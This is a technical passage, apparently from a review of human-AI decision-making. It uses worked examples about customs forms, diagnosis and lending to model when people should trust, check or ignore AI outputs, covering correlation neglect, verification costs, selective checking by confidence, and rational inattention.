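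*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates the two forces at work:

benefit of AI help = v(A | H) − behavioural penalty.

The behavioural penalty is the expected loss from combining the two signals badly. For squared error and similar scoring rules, it equals the average distance between the person's decision and the best one, measured by the same rule. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient is sick, and the doctor's score is the squared difference between their stated probability of sickness and the truth (1 for sick, 0 for healthy).

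| | AI reads the same test | AI reads a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's expected error without AI | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Marginal value of the AI | 0 | 0.042 |
| Behavioural penalty | 0.020 | 0 |
| Doctor's expected error with AI | 0.180 | 0.118 |

In both columns the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor combines the answers in the same way, so whether the AI helps depends only on where its evidence comes from.

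Whether double-counting the test changes a yes-or-no decision depends on the threshold. If the doctor should treat above 50%, believing 94% instead of 80% makes no difference. If the treatment is dangerous and the doctor should give it only above 90%, double-counting leads them to give it without enough evidence. Double-counting can also make the test outweigh other evidence. If the patient's history favours health by 8 to 1, the odds of disease are 4:8 (33%) with the test counted once, but 16:8 (67%) with it counted twice.

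The decomposition assumes that the person uses their own information perfectly when they work alone. Real people make mistakes without AI too, so the benefit to them could be larger or smaller than the formula implies.

### When AI helps, harms or should decide alone

To find out when the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the framework adds a model of where information comes from. The state is a number, such as next year's sales, and the world contains many small, independent clues about it. The person sees some of these clues, the AI sees some, and each takes an average. The overlap is

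λ = (clues that both have) / (all the AI's clues).

If an AI uses ten clues and the person already has six of them, λ is 0.6.

The person in this model knows how accurate each source is but ignores the overlap. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the prior, the person's information and the AI's information, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. The expected squared errors are

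person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 2λτ_A/T² is the extra error caused by overlap, and it is zero when there is no overlap. The table shows which arrangement has the smallest error when the prior and the person's information both have a precision of 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
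|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

A weak AI starts to do harm when the overlap passes one half, because more than half of the information it gives repeats what the person already has. A stronger AI can add enough new information to make up for this, but if the overlap is high enough, the AI becomes better than the person before the two can usefully work together.

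If later versions of an AI draw more clues at random from the same pool, their overlap with the person stays about the same. Improvement then moves the AI right along one row of the table, and eventually the AI does best alone. That prediction assumes people never learn to allow for overlap. A rational agent who knew how the signals were related would do at least as well as the AI at any level of precision. The prediction also depends on how common correlation neglect is. The evidence cited for this comes from experiments on belief formation and one with radiologists.

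*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. A weak AI can harm a person who trusts it fully and ignores overlap once the overlap exceeds 50%. If the person gives the AI half the proper weight, harm begins only above 75%, so distrust partly protects people from double-counting. In the medical example, a doctor who gave the AI's reading half weight would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 4, reaching 89% rather than 94%. But the doctor would also waste half of any new evidence.

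Kong and colleagues estimated both habits from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting it could do little harm. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but couldn't show how much of the overlap people recognised. People's main mistake appeared to be distrust, since they gave the AI only 28.5% of the weight a rational agent would.

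However, some of this apparent distrust may come from missing information. The model assumes that people receive all of the AI's evidence. Kong and colleagues measured that evidence by how often the AI got each question right over as many as 50 attempts, but participants saw only its response, not that figure. People who can't tell whether the AI gets a question right nearly always or only half the time have good reason to give its answers less weight.

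Kong and colleagues link trust to Guo and colleagues' reliance loss, and they link awareness of overlap to discrimination loss. The match is rough because giving the AI more weight changes both how often a person follows it and in which cases.

### When the person doesn't know how good the AI is

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows how accurate their own estimates are and how the AI's estimates relate to them, but not how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. A scientist could be in this position, since asking an AI to predict the results of a hundred experiments is easy but running them is expensive. The scientist wants a rule for using the AI that never does worse on average than ignoring it, for any level of AI accuracy they think possible, and that sometimes does better.

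If the scientist knew how the AI's estimates related to the truth, they could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, it matters whether the two make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe rule exists if the AI's estimates have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's. If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe rule exists only when

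γ < δ × s.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person thinks possible, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is error. If δ is 0.4, a novice with an s of 0.5 can use the AI safely as long as γ is below 0.2. For an expert with an s of 0.1, the limit is 0.04.

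A person may not know which way to adjust their estimate. If the AI's estimate is higher than they would expect given their own, that is usually a reason to revise upwards. But if the person and the AI share enough of their errors, it can be a sign that the true value is lower than the person thought.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of social science results. The ForecastBench correlation may be high partly because a surprising event makes everyone who thought it unlikely wrong in the same direction. The researchers also tried prompts designed to make the AI think differently from people, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

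De Oliveira and colleagues study the opposite gap in knowledge, where a person understands each source separately but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. With two states and two actions, the highest guaranteed payoff comes from using the better source and ignoring the other. In the Covid example, a doctor who assumed that cough and fever were independent would give the drug to everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. That would earn 8.75 points per patient if the assumption were right but could earn as little as 7.5 if it were wrong, compared with 8.5 from using cough alone.

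These models therefore make different assumptions about what the decision-maker knows.

| | Accuracy of the other source | Overlap or correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Known | Known |
| *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* | Known | Ignored |
| Kong and colleagues | Known, but the person may discount the source | Partly recognised |
| Byun and Wilder | Unknown, above a minimum | Correlation of estimates known, shared errors limited |
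| De Oliveira and colleagues | Known | Unknown |

A doctor who ignores an AI with useful new information falls short of Guo and colleagues' benchmark. But ignoring the AI is the best choice by de Oliveira and colleagues' worst-case standard if the doctor's own judgment is the better source and the doctor knows nothing about how their information overlaps with the AI's. In all five models, consulting the AI takes no time or effort.

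## When checking an AI output is worth the cost

Checking takes time, so a person who lets some of an AI's errors through may still be making the best available choice. For example, an import clerk whose AI fills in customs forms can send a form as it stands, check it against the shipping documents first, or fill in a new one by hand.

### Accept, check or redo

Let p be the AI's accuracy, L the loss when a wrong form goes out, c the cost of a check and r the cost of repairing a form that the clerk knows to be wrong. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a check finds an error that is there. Assume for now that the clerk never mistakes a correct form for a wrong one. The expected cost per form is then

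accepting: (1 − p)L

checking: c + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L].

A clerk who checks pays c every time, r when the check finds an error and L when it misses one. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that checking is better when

(1 − p) × d × (L − r) > c.

The left-hand side is the chance that a check finds an error, multiplied by what the clerk saves by finding it.

Suppose a wrong form costs €200 in fines and delays, a check costs €5 of the clerk's time and finds 80% of errors, and a repair costs €20. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting its forms unchecked costs €10.00 per form on average, and checking them costs 5 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200) = €7.80. The table adds the third option, filling in the form by hand, which is assumed to cost €20 and always be correct.

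| AI accuracy | Accept | Check | Fill in by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | €60.00 | €21.80 | €20.00 |
| 85% | €30.00 | €13.40 | €20.00 |
| 95% | €10.00 | €7.80 | €20.00 |
| 97% | €6.00 | €6.68 | €20.00 |
| 99% | €2.00 | €5.56 | €20.00 |

The clerk should work by hand if the AI's accuracy is below about 73%, check its forms between 73% and 96.5%, and accept them above that.

Improving the AI's accuracy from 95% to 97% therefore raises the share of wrong final forms from 1% to 3%, because the clerk stops checking. The gross payoff, which counts only the quality of the final forms, falls by €4.00 per form, but the clerk saves €5.80 in checks and repairs, so the net payoff rises by €1.80. An auditor who counted only the wrong forms would wrongly conclude that the clerk had become careless. The AI would have to reach 99% accuracy for its unchecked forms to contain as few errors as the checked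 ones did at 95%.

To choose between accepting and checking, the clerk needs to know only (1 − p) × d, the share of checks that find an error, and not p and d separately. Each error found saves €180 and each check costs €5, so checking pays if it finds an error in more than one form in 36. It therefore pays at 95% accuracy, where it finds an error in one form in 25, but not at 97%, where it finds one in about 42.

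*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a more general version, called the verification surplus, for a worker who can also choose how hard to check. The worker redoes the task after finding an error and may get it wrong again. If only 90% of the clerk's repairs were right, finding an error would save 0.9 × 200 − 20 = €160 instead of €180, and checking would stop being worthwhile at 96.1% AI accuracy instead of 96.5%.

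Higher stakes have a larger effect. If a wrong form cost €400, checking would be worth the cost as long as the AI was right less than 98.4% of the time. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) finds the same tendency in a model of a market where firms can check AI answers before reselling them. Firms check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose from errors.

### False alarms

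A clerk may also judge a correct form to be wrong and redo it unnecessarily. If this happens to a share f of the correct forms, it adds p × f × r to the cost of checking. With an AI that is right 95% of the time and a false-alarm rate of 12%, this adds 0.95 × 0.12 × 20 = €2.28. Checking then costs €10.08, slightly more than accepting. False alarms add this much, even though each costs only a tenth as much as a missed error, because there are 19 correct forms for every wrong one.

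If the AI is accurate enough, even a free check is worthless because too many of its flags are false alarms. One flag for a rare disease was too weak to justify treatment for the same reason. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and a program checks its forms at no cost, catching 80% of the wrong forms and flagging 12% of the correct ones, as before. Only about 6% of the flagged forms are wrong. Sending a flagged form costs about €13 on average and redoing it costs €20, so the clerk should ignore the flag.

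A more expensive check isn't always better. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of automated checks in AI workflows, found that costlier checks did not always increase accuracy, and that redundant ones sometimes reduced it by introducing conflicting judgments. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a method for selecting the best of an AI's attempts at a long task. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method cost $1.44 per task, a tenth as much as an alternative, and produced twice the improvement.

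### From medical tests to automation

This way of valuing a check goes back to decision analysis in the 1960s. In Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of information value, the worth of reducing uncertainty depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. This limits what anyone should pay for a check. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a check that found every error and raised no false alarms would save the clerk 0.05 × €180 = €9.00 per form, so no check is worth more than that. At 97% accuracy the limit is €5.40, and a €5 check is worthwhile only if it finds at least 93% of errors.

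Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, test first, or treat without testing. They used decision analysis to derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. The clerk's problem has the same structure, with an error in place of the disease and redoing the form in place of the treatment. Without false alarms, the two thresholds are error probabilities of 3.5% and 26.8%. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, they are 5.1% and 23.5%, so false alarms narrow the range in which checking is worthwhile.

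Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that these thresholds assume a test with fixed rates of detection and false alarms. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Treating the rates as fixed leads doctors to test too little. The clerk could also check too little for this reason. Checking seemed to bring no gain when the AI was 95% accurate and the check had a false-alarm rate of 12%. But if the clerk redid only the forms with clearer signs of error, the check might find 70% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Checking would then cost €9.27 per form, compared with €10.00 for accepting.

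*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It combines each one's rates of misses and false alarms with the costs of those mistakes and the prior probability of a failure. A change in that probability can change which of the two is better. For example, the clerk finds 80% of errors with 12% false alarms, and a program might find 50% with 2% false alarms. If 5% of forms are wrong, mistakes and repairs cost €5.08 per form with the clerk and €5.88 with the program, ignoring the cost of the clerk's time. If 1% are wrong, they cost €2.94 with the clerk and €1.50 with the program, because the clerk's extra false alarms now cost more than the program's extra misses.

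Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms often call operators complacent when they monitor automation too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the fault may lie in "poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). They proposed comparing operators with an optimal monitoring strategy and calling them complacent only if they check the automation less often than that strategy requires. An operator who follows it can still miss a failure that happens between checks.

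*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this to data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a cost to each pattern of looking and compared participants with the lowest-cost pattern. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which could be mistaken for complacency. But they became more efficient over time, which complacency would not explain. Unlike in the clerk's problem, the best strategy in this model did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

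### Choosing which outputs to check

So far the clerk has had no way to tell which forms the AI is more likely to get wrong. In the next example, the AI reports how confident it is about each form. Its overall error rate is still 3%, but the rate is 11% for the fifth of forms where it is least confident and 1% for the rest.

| | Share of forms | Accept | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (11% wrong) | 20% | €22.00 | €11.16 |
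| High confidence (1% wrong) | 80% | €2.00 | €5.56 |
| All forms | 100% | €6.00 | €6.68 |

Checking everything is worse than checking nothing, but checking only the low-confidence forms costs 0.2 × 11.16 + 0.8 × 2.00 = €3.83 per form. It also cuts the share of forms that go out wrong from 3% to 1.2%.

A good confidence signal can be worth more than extra accuracy. An AI that is wrong on 21% of the fifth of forms where its confidence is lowest, and on 1% of the rest, has an overall error rate of 5%. The clerk's cost with this AI is €4.95 per form, compared with €6.00 for an AI that is wrong on only 3% of forms but gives no indication of which ones are likely to be wrong.

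Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a simpler choice between accepting an AI's recommendation and solving the task without it. The person is right with probability q, solving the task costs r, and a wrong decision is worse than a right one by L. If the AI's stated confidence is the true probability that it is right, the person should accept when

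confidence ≥ q − r/L.

For a clerk who never makes mistakes, the threshold is 1 − 20/200 = 90%. For one who gets 97% of forms right, it is 87%. In Bansal and colleagues' examples, the cost of solving the task is half the reward for a correct decision. If the penalty for a mistake equals that reward, a person who is always right should accept the AI's recommendation at 75% confidence, and a person who is right 80% of the time should accept it at 55%. If the penalty is five times the reward, the threshold for the person who is always right rises to about 92%.

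Below the threshold the person ignores the AI, so its accuracy there doesn't matter. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of their own accuracy. For predictions of hospital deaths, one model's expected team payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while its accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. However, that measure is calculated from the probability the model assigned to the true answer. When the researchers calculated payoffs from the decisions themselves, the new model did worse, at 0.765 against 0.800, as it did on all four real-world datasets. The experiment supports the argument that accuracy is the wrong target, but training for expected team payoff didn't lead to better decisions on real data.

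The formula also assumes that the AI's confidence is accurate. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how useful stated confidence is for deciding what to review. Four AI models did six kinds of financial paperwork, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling an account. Ahuja calculated how much of the output a person would have to review, starting with the least confident answers, to keep the remaining errors within 1%.

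| | Accuracy | Share to review | Error limit met | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 setups | 9.7 s |
| Gives sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Also checks its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

Asking for sources and confidence halved the review without making the answers more accurate. Adding the self-check more than doubled the time the plain tool took, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Ahuja calls the version with the self-check the only one that exceeded the error limit, but the version without it also did so in three setups, so the two differ by only one setup.

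The usefulness of the AI's confidence depended heavily on the task. It was almost useless on summaries of long documents, where the AI was more confident in a correct claim than an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) found a similar dependence when a larger model estimated how far to trust a smaller one's answers. Using the larger model this way was cost-effective on easy science questions but not on medical ones.

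Ahuja set each confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half. Choosing the cut-off after seeing all the errors would have lowered the plain tool's review share from 100% to 37.5%, but no reviewer could have achieved that. For the tool that stated its confidence, the same choice would have lowered the share only from 49% to 40%.

No people took part in these reviews, and the calculation assumes that every reviewed error is corrected. Keeping errors below a set limit is also a different goal from minimizing expected cost. The clerk's best policy leaves 1.2% of forms wrong, which would exceed Ahuja's limit, but checking more forms would cost more than it saved.

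Selective checking matters for automated checks too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) examines coding agents, AI systems that write software in many steps. A check costs computing time, but it can shorten the job by stopping the agent from pursuing a bad idea. Checking every step cost between 2.1 and 3.9 times as much as checking none. With checks on 15% of steps, the job had to become 22% shorter to cover the expense if the agent's own model did the checking, or 10% shorter if a small local model did it. The largest reductions the researchers observed were 17% and 19%, so only the local model could pay for itself. (This comparison leaves out any improvement in the software.)

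### Errors that cluster

The rule treats each output as a separate gamble. This works badly when one cause produces many errors. Suppose customs forms arrive in batches of 100 from the same supplier, and in 3% of batches the AI misreads the supplier's product codes and gets every form wrong. The overall error rate is 3%, so by the rule for single forms the clerk should check nothing, at an expected cost of €600 per batch. But if the clerk checks one form and redoes the whole batch when it is wrong, the expected cost is

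5 + 0.03 × (0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 20,000) = €173.

One €5 check saves €427 because it carries information about 99 other forms.

Clustering of errors also matters within a long task. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 36.6% of the time. To keep an 80% chance that each stretch of work is error-free, a person would have to check every 22 steps, so the effort of checking grows with the length of the task unless tests or formal proofs can do it. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster, more runs will be entirely correct, and the faulty ones will contain more mistakes.

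It is a more serious problem if the checker makes the same mistakes as the AI. The detection probability d is an average over all errors, and a second AI may catch careless slips but miss a misunderstanding that it shares. If it finds 80% of slips and no shared errors, and half of all errors are shared, d is only 40%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a €5 check would then save 0.05 × 0.4 × 180 = €3.60 on average, so it wouldn't be worth buying. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that AI systems that verify their own work can't detect errors they make consistently. *VeriHarness* reports cases in which all ten of an AI's attempts at a task contained the same wrong claim, and an AI assigned to challenge the consensus upheld the claim.

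Ahuja ran into this problem with the study's own answer key. One entry was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because its answer matched the key's error. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

### Checks that teach

A clerk with a new AI doesn't know its error rate, and checking its work can help reveal it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI gets 1% of forms wrong and a 20% chance that it gets 11% wrong. The average is 3%, and with only one form to send, the clerk should accept it without checking. With 1,000 forms to send, accepting them all would cost €6,000 on average. Checking the first 50 costs only €34 more than accepting them, and the results help the clerk decide whether to check the other 950. If the clerk continues checking only when at least two errors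 have turned up, the expected total falls to about €4,260.

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) builds this kind of learning into a simulation of people reading online answers, some written by humans and some by ChatGPT. Each simulated reader can accept, verify or discard an answer. Verifying gives the right verdict 80% of the time and uses up part of a limited budget of effort. It also teaches the reader more about the source, because what a reader notices after accepting an unchecked answer counts for only 30% as much. Readers with limited effort verified 34.5% of answers, compared with 70.2% when effort was unlimited, and their regret was four percentage points higher. These figures depend on assumptions about how much effort verifying takes and how often it catches errors, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how real readers handle it.

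A clerk who accepts every form the AI is confident about may not notice when its accuracy drops. If an update makes the AI worse, or a new supplier sends documents unlike any it has processed, the clerk may not find out until the fines arrive. Bansal and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their own policy of accepting confident recommendations without further thought could be dangerous in practice. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, a trade article on AI monitoring systems, recommends regularly reviewing a sample of the cases in which the system was confident and raised no alarm. For the customs clerk, checking one in 50 high-confidence forms would add about six cents to the average cost of a form.

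## How limited attention changes the best use of AI advice

The customs clerk could make only one check, which took a fixed amount of effort. Someone reading a scan or a loan file can choose how long to study it, from a few seconds to an hour, and which details to look at. Economists model this choice as rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in 2003. In this model, a person decides how much to learn before acting, and removing more uncertainty takes more effort.

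### Buying information

These models usually measure uncertainty by entropy. If a question has two possible answers and a person gives one of them probability p, their uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 at 80%, 0.29 at 95% and zero at certainty. If each bit costs k, an investigation costs

k × (uncertainty before − average uncertainty after).

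Suppose a loan officer earns one point for each correct decision, a bit costs half a point, and half of all applicants would repay.

| The officer investigates until | Gross payoff | Cost of effort | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| They decide without looking | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% sure | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 95% sure | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Certain | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The officer's best choice is to stop at 80%. An auditor who counted only mistakes might call this careless, and might say the same of the customs clerk's unchecked forms.

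For a reward of w points, it is best to stop investigating once the odds of being right reach 2^(w/k) to 1, which here is 4 to 1. This threshold doesn't depend on how sure the officer is at the start. An officer who begins between 20% and 80% sure that an applicant will repay investigates until they are 80% sure one way or the other. An officer who begins outside that range decides at once.

### What AI input does to accuracy, errors and effort

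In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) add an AI to this model. A case is good only if two conditions hold, and the AI checks one of them without error and without any effort from the person. If that condition fails, the case is bad; otherwise, the person still has to judge the other condition.

For the loan officer, the conditions could be sound finances and a realistic business plan, with the AI checking the finances. The table applies the model to two groups of applicants. Among ordinary applicants, 40% are good, 50% pass the AI's check, and 80% of those who pass are good. Among high-risk applicants, 15% are good, 30% pass, and 50% of those who pass are good.

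| | Ordinary, no AI | Ordinary, with AI | High-risk, no AI | High-risk, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Wrong approvals | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| Wrong refusals | 13.3% | 0% | 15% | 3% |
| Cost of effort | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

When the AI passes an ordinary applicant, the officer becomes 80% sure that the applicant will repay, so they approve the loan without reading further. The officer makes half as many mistakes as before, but more of those mistakes are bad loans. A bank that looked only at defaults would conclude that the AI had made the officer's decisions worse.

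With high-risk applicants, the AI gives the officer more work. Without it, the officer refuses them all without reading their files. An applicant the AI passes is as likely to be good as bad, so the file becomes worth reading. If each bit of information took half as much effort, the officer would investigate these applicants even without the AI, and the AI would reduce the officer's effort from 0.07 to 0.05. This pattern fits the finding in *Human and Machine* that AI input increases effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

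The AI never lowers overall accuracy in this model. An officer who investigates ends up 80% sure, and one who doesn't is already at least that sure. The AI may make an officer less sure about some applicants but more sure about others, and the gain is always at least as large as the loss. Boyacı and colleagues show that this also holds for people who only partly trust the AI, although partial trust can increase wrong refusals instead of wrong approvals.

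### Over-reliance by an optimal decision-maker

*Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, presents a companion model in which the AI is either always right or no better than a coin toss, and the person doesn't know which. If both are equally likely, its recommendations are right 75% of the time. An officer who starts at 50% is therefore 75% sure after seeing a recommendation, and investigates a little more to reach 80%.

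This officer's net payoff, 0.755 points per case, is the highest available. Copying the AI every time would give 0.75, and investigating until certain would give 0.59. Yet out of 100 cases, the officer accepts about 18 of the AI's 25 wrong recommendations and rejects about 2 of its 75 right ones, which is severe over-reliance by the outcome-based standard.

An explanation can help in this model by revealing which kind of AI the person has. With a perfect explanation, the officer would accept 5 wrong recommendations and reject 5 right ones, making 90 correct decisions instead of 80. The officer's mental effort would also rise from 0.04 to 0.07, because the officer has to assess the case unaided whenever the AI turns out to be useless. Boyacı and colleagues prove that as explanations get better, over-reliance falls or stays the same while under-reliance rises or stays the same. Explanations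 below a certain quality don't affect either one. A study that measured only under-reliance could therefore make a useful explanation look harmful.

### Stopping the search too early

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that with two states, free advice never lowers the expected gross payoff, whatever the actions and payoffs. The proof covers a broad class of information costs, including entropy. With three states, accurate advice can make decisions worse.

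In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients who may be severely ill (prior probability 0.1), at low risk (0.3), or harmed by the treatment (0.6). Leaving a patient untreated scores zero, and each bit of information the doctor uses lowers the score by about 0.69 points. The AI identifies every severe case without error and gives no other information. The results below are scaled to 1,000 patients.

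| | Severe | Low-risk | Harmed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Points for treating one | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Treated without AI | 86 | 133 | 9 |
| Treated with AI | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Without the AI, the doctor's decisions earn 364 points, and subtracting 244 for effort leaves a net payoff of 120. With the AI, the decisions earn only 300 points, but the doctor does no further investigation, so the net payoff is also 300. The AI therefore lowers the gross payoff by 17.6% but more than doubles the net payoff.

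The AI finds 14 more severe cases, but the doctor no longer treats any of the low-risk patients. Without the AI, the doctor examined patients to find both the severe cases and the low-risk patients who would benefit a little. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, the smaller benefit alone doesn't justify the effort of telling the remaining patients apart, so the doctor stops looking. With two states there is only one question to investigate, so advice can't answer one question and lead the person to abandon another.

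To find out when this can happen, Chen and colleagues define G(μ) as the gross payoff that a person reaches from a starting belief μ after choosing the investigation with the best net payoff. Advice replaces the starting belief with several possible ones, each with some probability, so its effect is the average of G over those beliefs minus G at the original one. In the example this is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.364 = −0.064 points per patient.

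Advice never lowers the gross payoff if G is convex, meaning that its value at an average of beliefs is never above the average of its values at those beliefs. If G isn't convex, some yes-or-no advice will lower the gross payoff.

Small improvements to the AI don't remove the problem. An AI that revealed every patient's condition would raise the gross payoff to 600 points. But one that always identified severe cases and revealed the exact condition of only a random share of patients would lead to better decisions than no AI only if that share exceeded 21%. Making advice easier to read can also make decisions worse. If a bit of information took the doctor more effort to get from the AI's report than from examining the patient, the doctor would ignore the report and still earn 364 points gross. A report that took no effort to read would lower this to 300.

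With entropy costs, advice can never lower the doctor's net payoff. Chen and colleagues also give an example with a different cost function in which advice lowers both gross and net payoff. This is possible because the same test can cost more, on average, after the advice than before it.

### Shifting attention to the wrong distinctions

Advice can also lower the gross payoff even when the person keeps investigating. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, someone sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. Each urgent category contains 12.7% of cases, and correctly sorting an urgent case earns 30 points. Routine cases make up the other 62% and earn 5 points each when sorted correctly. Investigating takes so much attention that the person does only slightly better than guessing.

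Without AI, the person ignores the routine category, concentrates on telling the urgent ones apart, and gets 40% of urgent cases right. The AI then reports whether a case comes from a group that is 70% routine or one that is 30% routine. In the mostly routine group, the person now calls most cases routine and pays less attention to telling urgent cases apart. Across both groups, their accuracy rises from 0% to 77% on routine cases but falls from 40% to 19% on urgent ones.

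Gross payoff falls by 0.6%, because the gains on routine cases nearly offset the losses on urgent ones, while the cost of effort falls by 46%. An average score would barely change, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each category. They prove that, with entropy costs, advice can't cause this kind of harm in sorting tasks that have equal stakes across categories or only three categories.

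Both examples show that such losses are possible, and Chen and colleagues prove that the losses persist when the numbers change slightly. Neither the examples nor the proof shows how often real decisions have this structure.

### Narrowing the options

Some AI systems direct attention more openly, by giving a list of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a telehealth doctor with limited time for each patient. Without a list, the conditions the doctor considers may depend on which cases they have seen recently. A list can focus the doctor's attention on a few possibilities.

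Rational inattention gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose a skin complaint could be any of ten equally likely conditions, a correct diagnosis is worth one point, and a bit costs half a point, as before. From Chen and colleagues' formula for equal stakes, the doctor's accuracy is

q × 4 / (3 + n),

where n is the number of conditions the doctor considers and q is the chance that the right one is among them. With all ten, accuracy is 31%. If the AI narrows the list to three equally likely conditions with a combined probability of 90%, accuracy rises to 60%.

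The best policy is then never to diagnose any of the seven excluded conditions, even though one patient in ten has one of them. But if recognising one of those conditions were worth more than about 2.5 points, the doctor should keep looking for it. A list built only to reach 90% coverage doesn't account for how much recognising each condition is worth.

Hullman and colleagues also note that the list doesn't show how likely each condition on it is, and that the 90% coverage is an average over many cases and may be much lower for some kinds of patient. A doctor who applied the average to every patient would be too quick to rule out conditions that aren't on the list for those patients.

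### Whether effort belongs in the benchmark

Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark does not account for effort. If the loan file contains the answer, the officer who used the 75%-accurate AI falls short of that benchmark on 20 cases in 100, even though avoiding those mistakes would have taken more effort than it was worth. Here too, the benchmark is useful as an upper limit on performance, but falling short of it is a poor reason to blame the officer.

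Chen and colleagues have a practical reason for judging advice by gross payoff, which leaves out the effort of deciding. Organisations often evaluate decisions separately from that effort, which the decision-maker bears privately and outsiders can hardly observe. There is also a moral reason to care about gross payoff, since the time a doctor saves does not help a low-risk patient who goes untreated.

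Another weakness of counting effort is that it can excuse almost any behavior if the researcher is free to choose how many points to deduct per bit of information. With a deduction of half a point, the officer should investigate a little after seeing the 75%-accurate recommendation, but with a deduction of 0.63 points or more, they should copy it without investigating. A researcher who sees only the copied answer can't tell which deduction the officer faced.

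Experiments can test the model more easily by varying the reward. For example, someone who stops at 80% for one point should stop at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for two points. Chen and colleagues also suggest recording follow-up tests, searches and record reviews alongside final decisions, to help distinguish misuse of advice from a rational cut in effort.

### The missing cost function

These models all assume a cost function for attention rather than measure it, and the function's shape matters as much as its scale. They also assume that the person knows how reliable the AI is and can plan the best investigation without effort.

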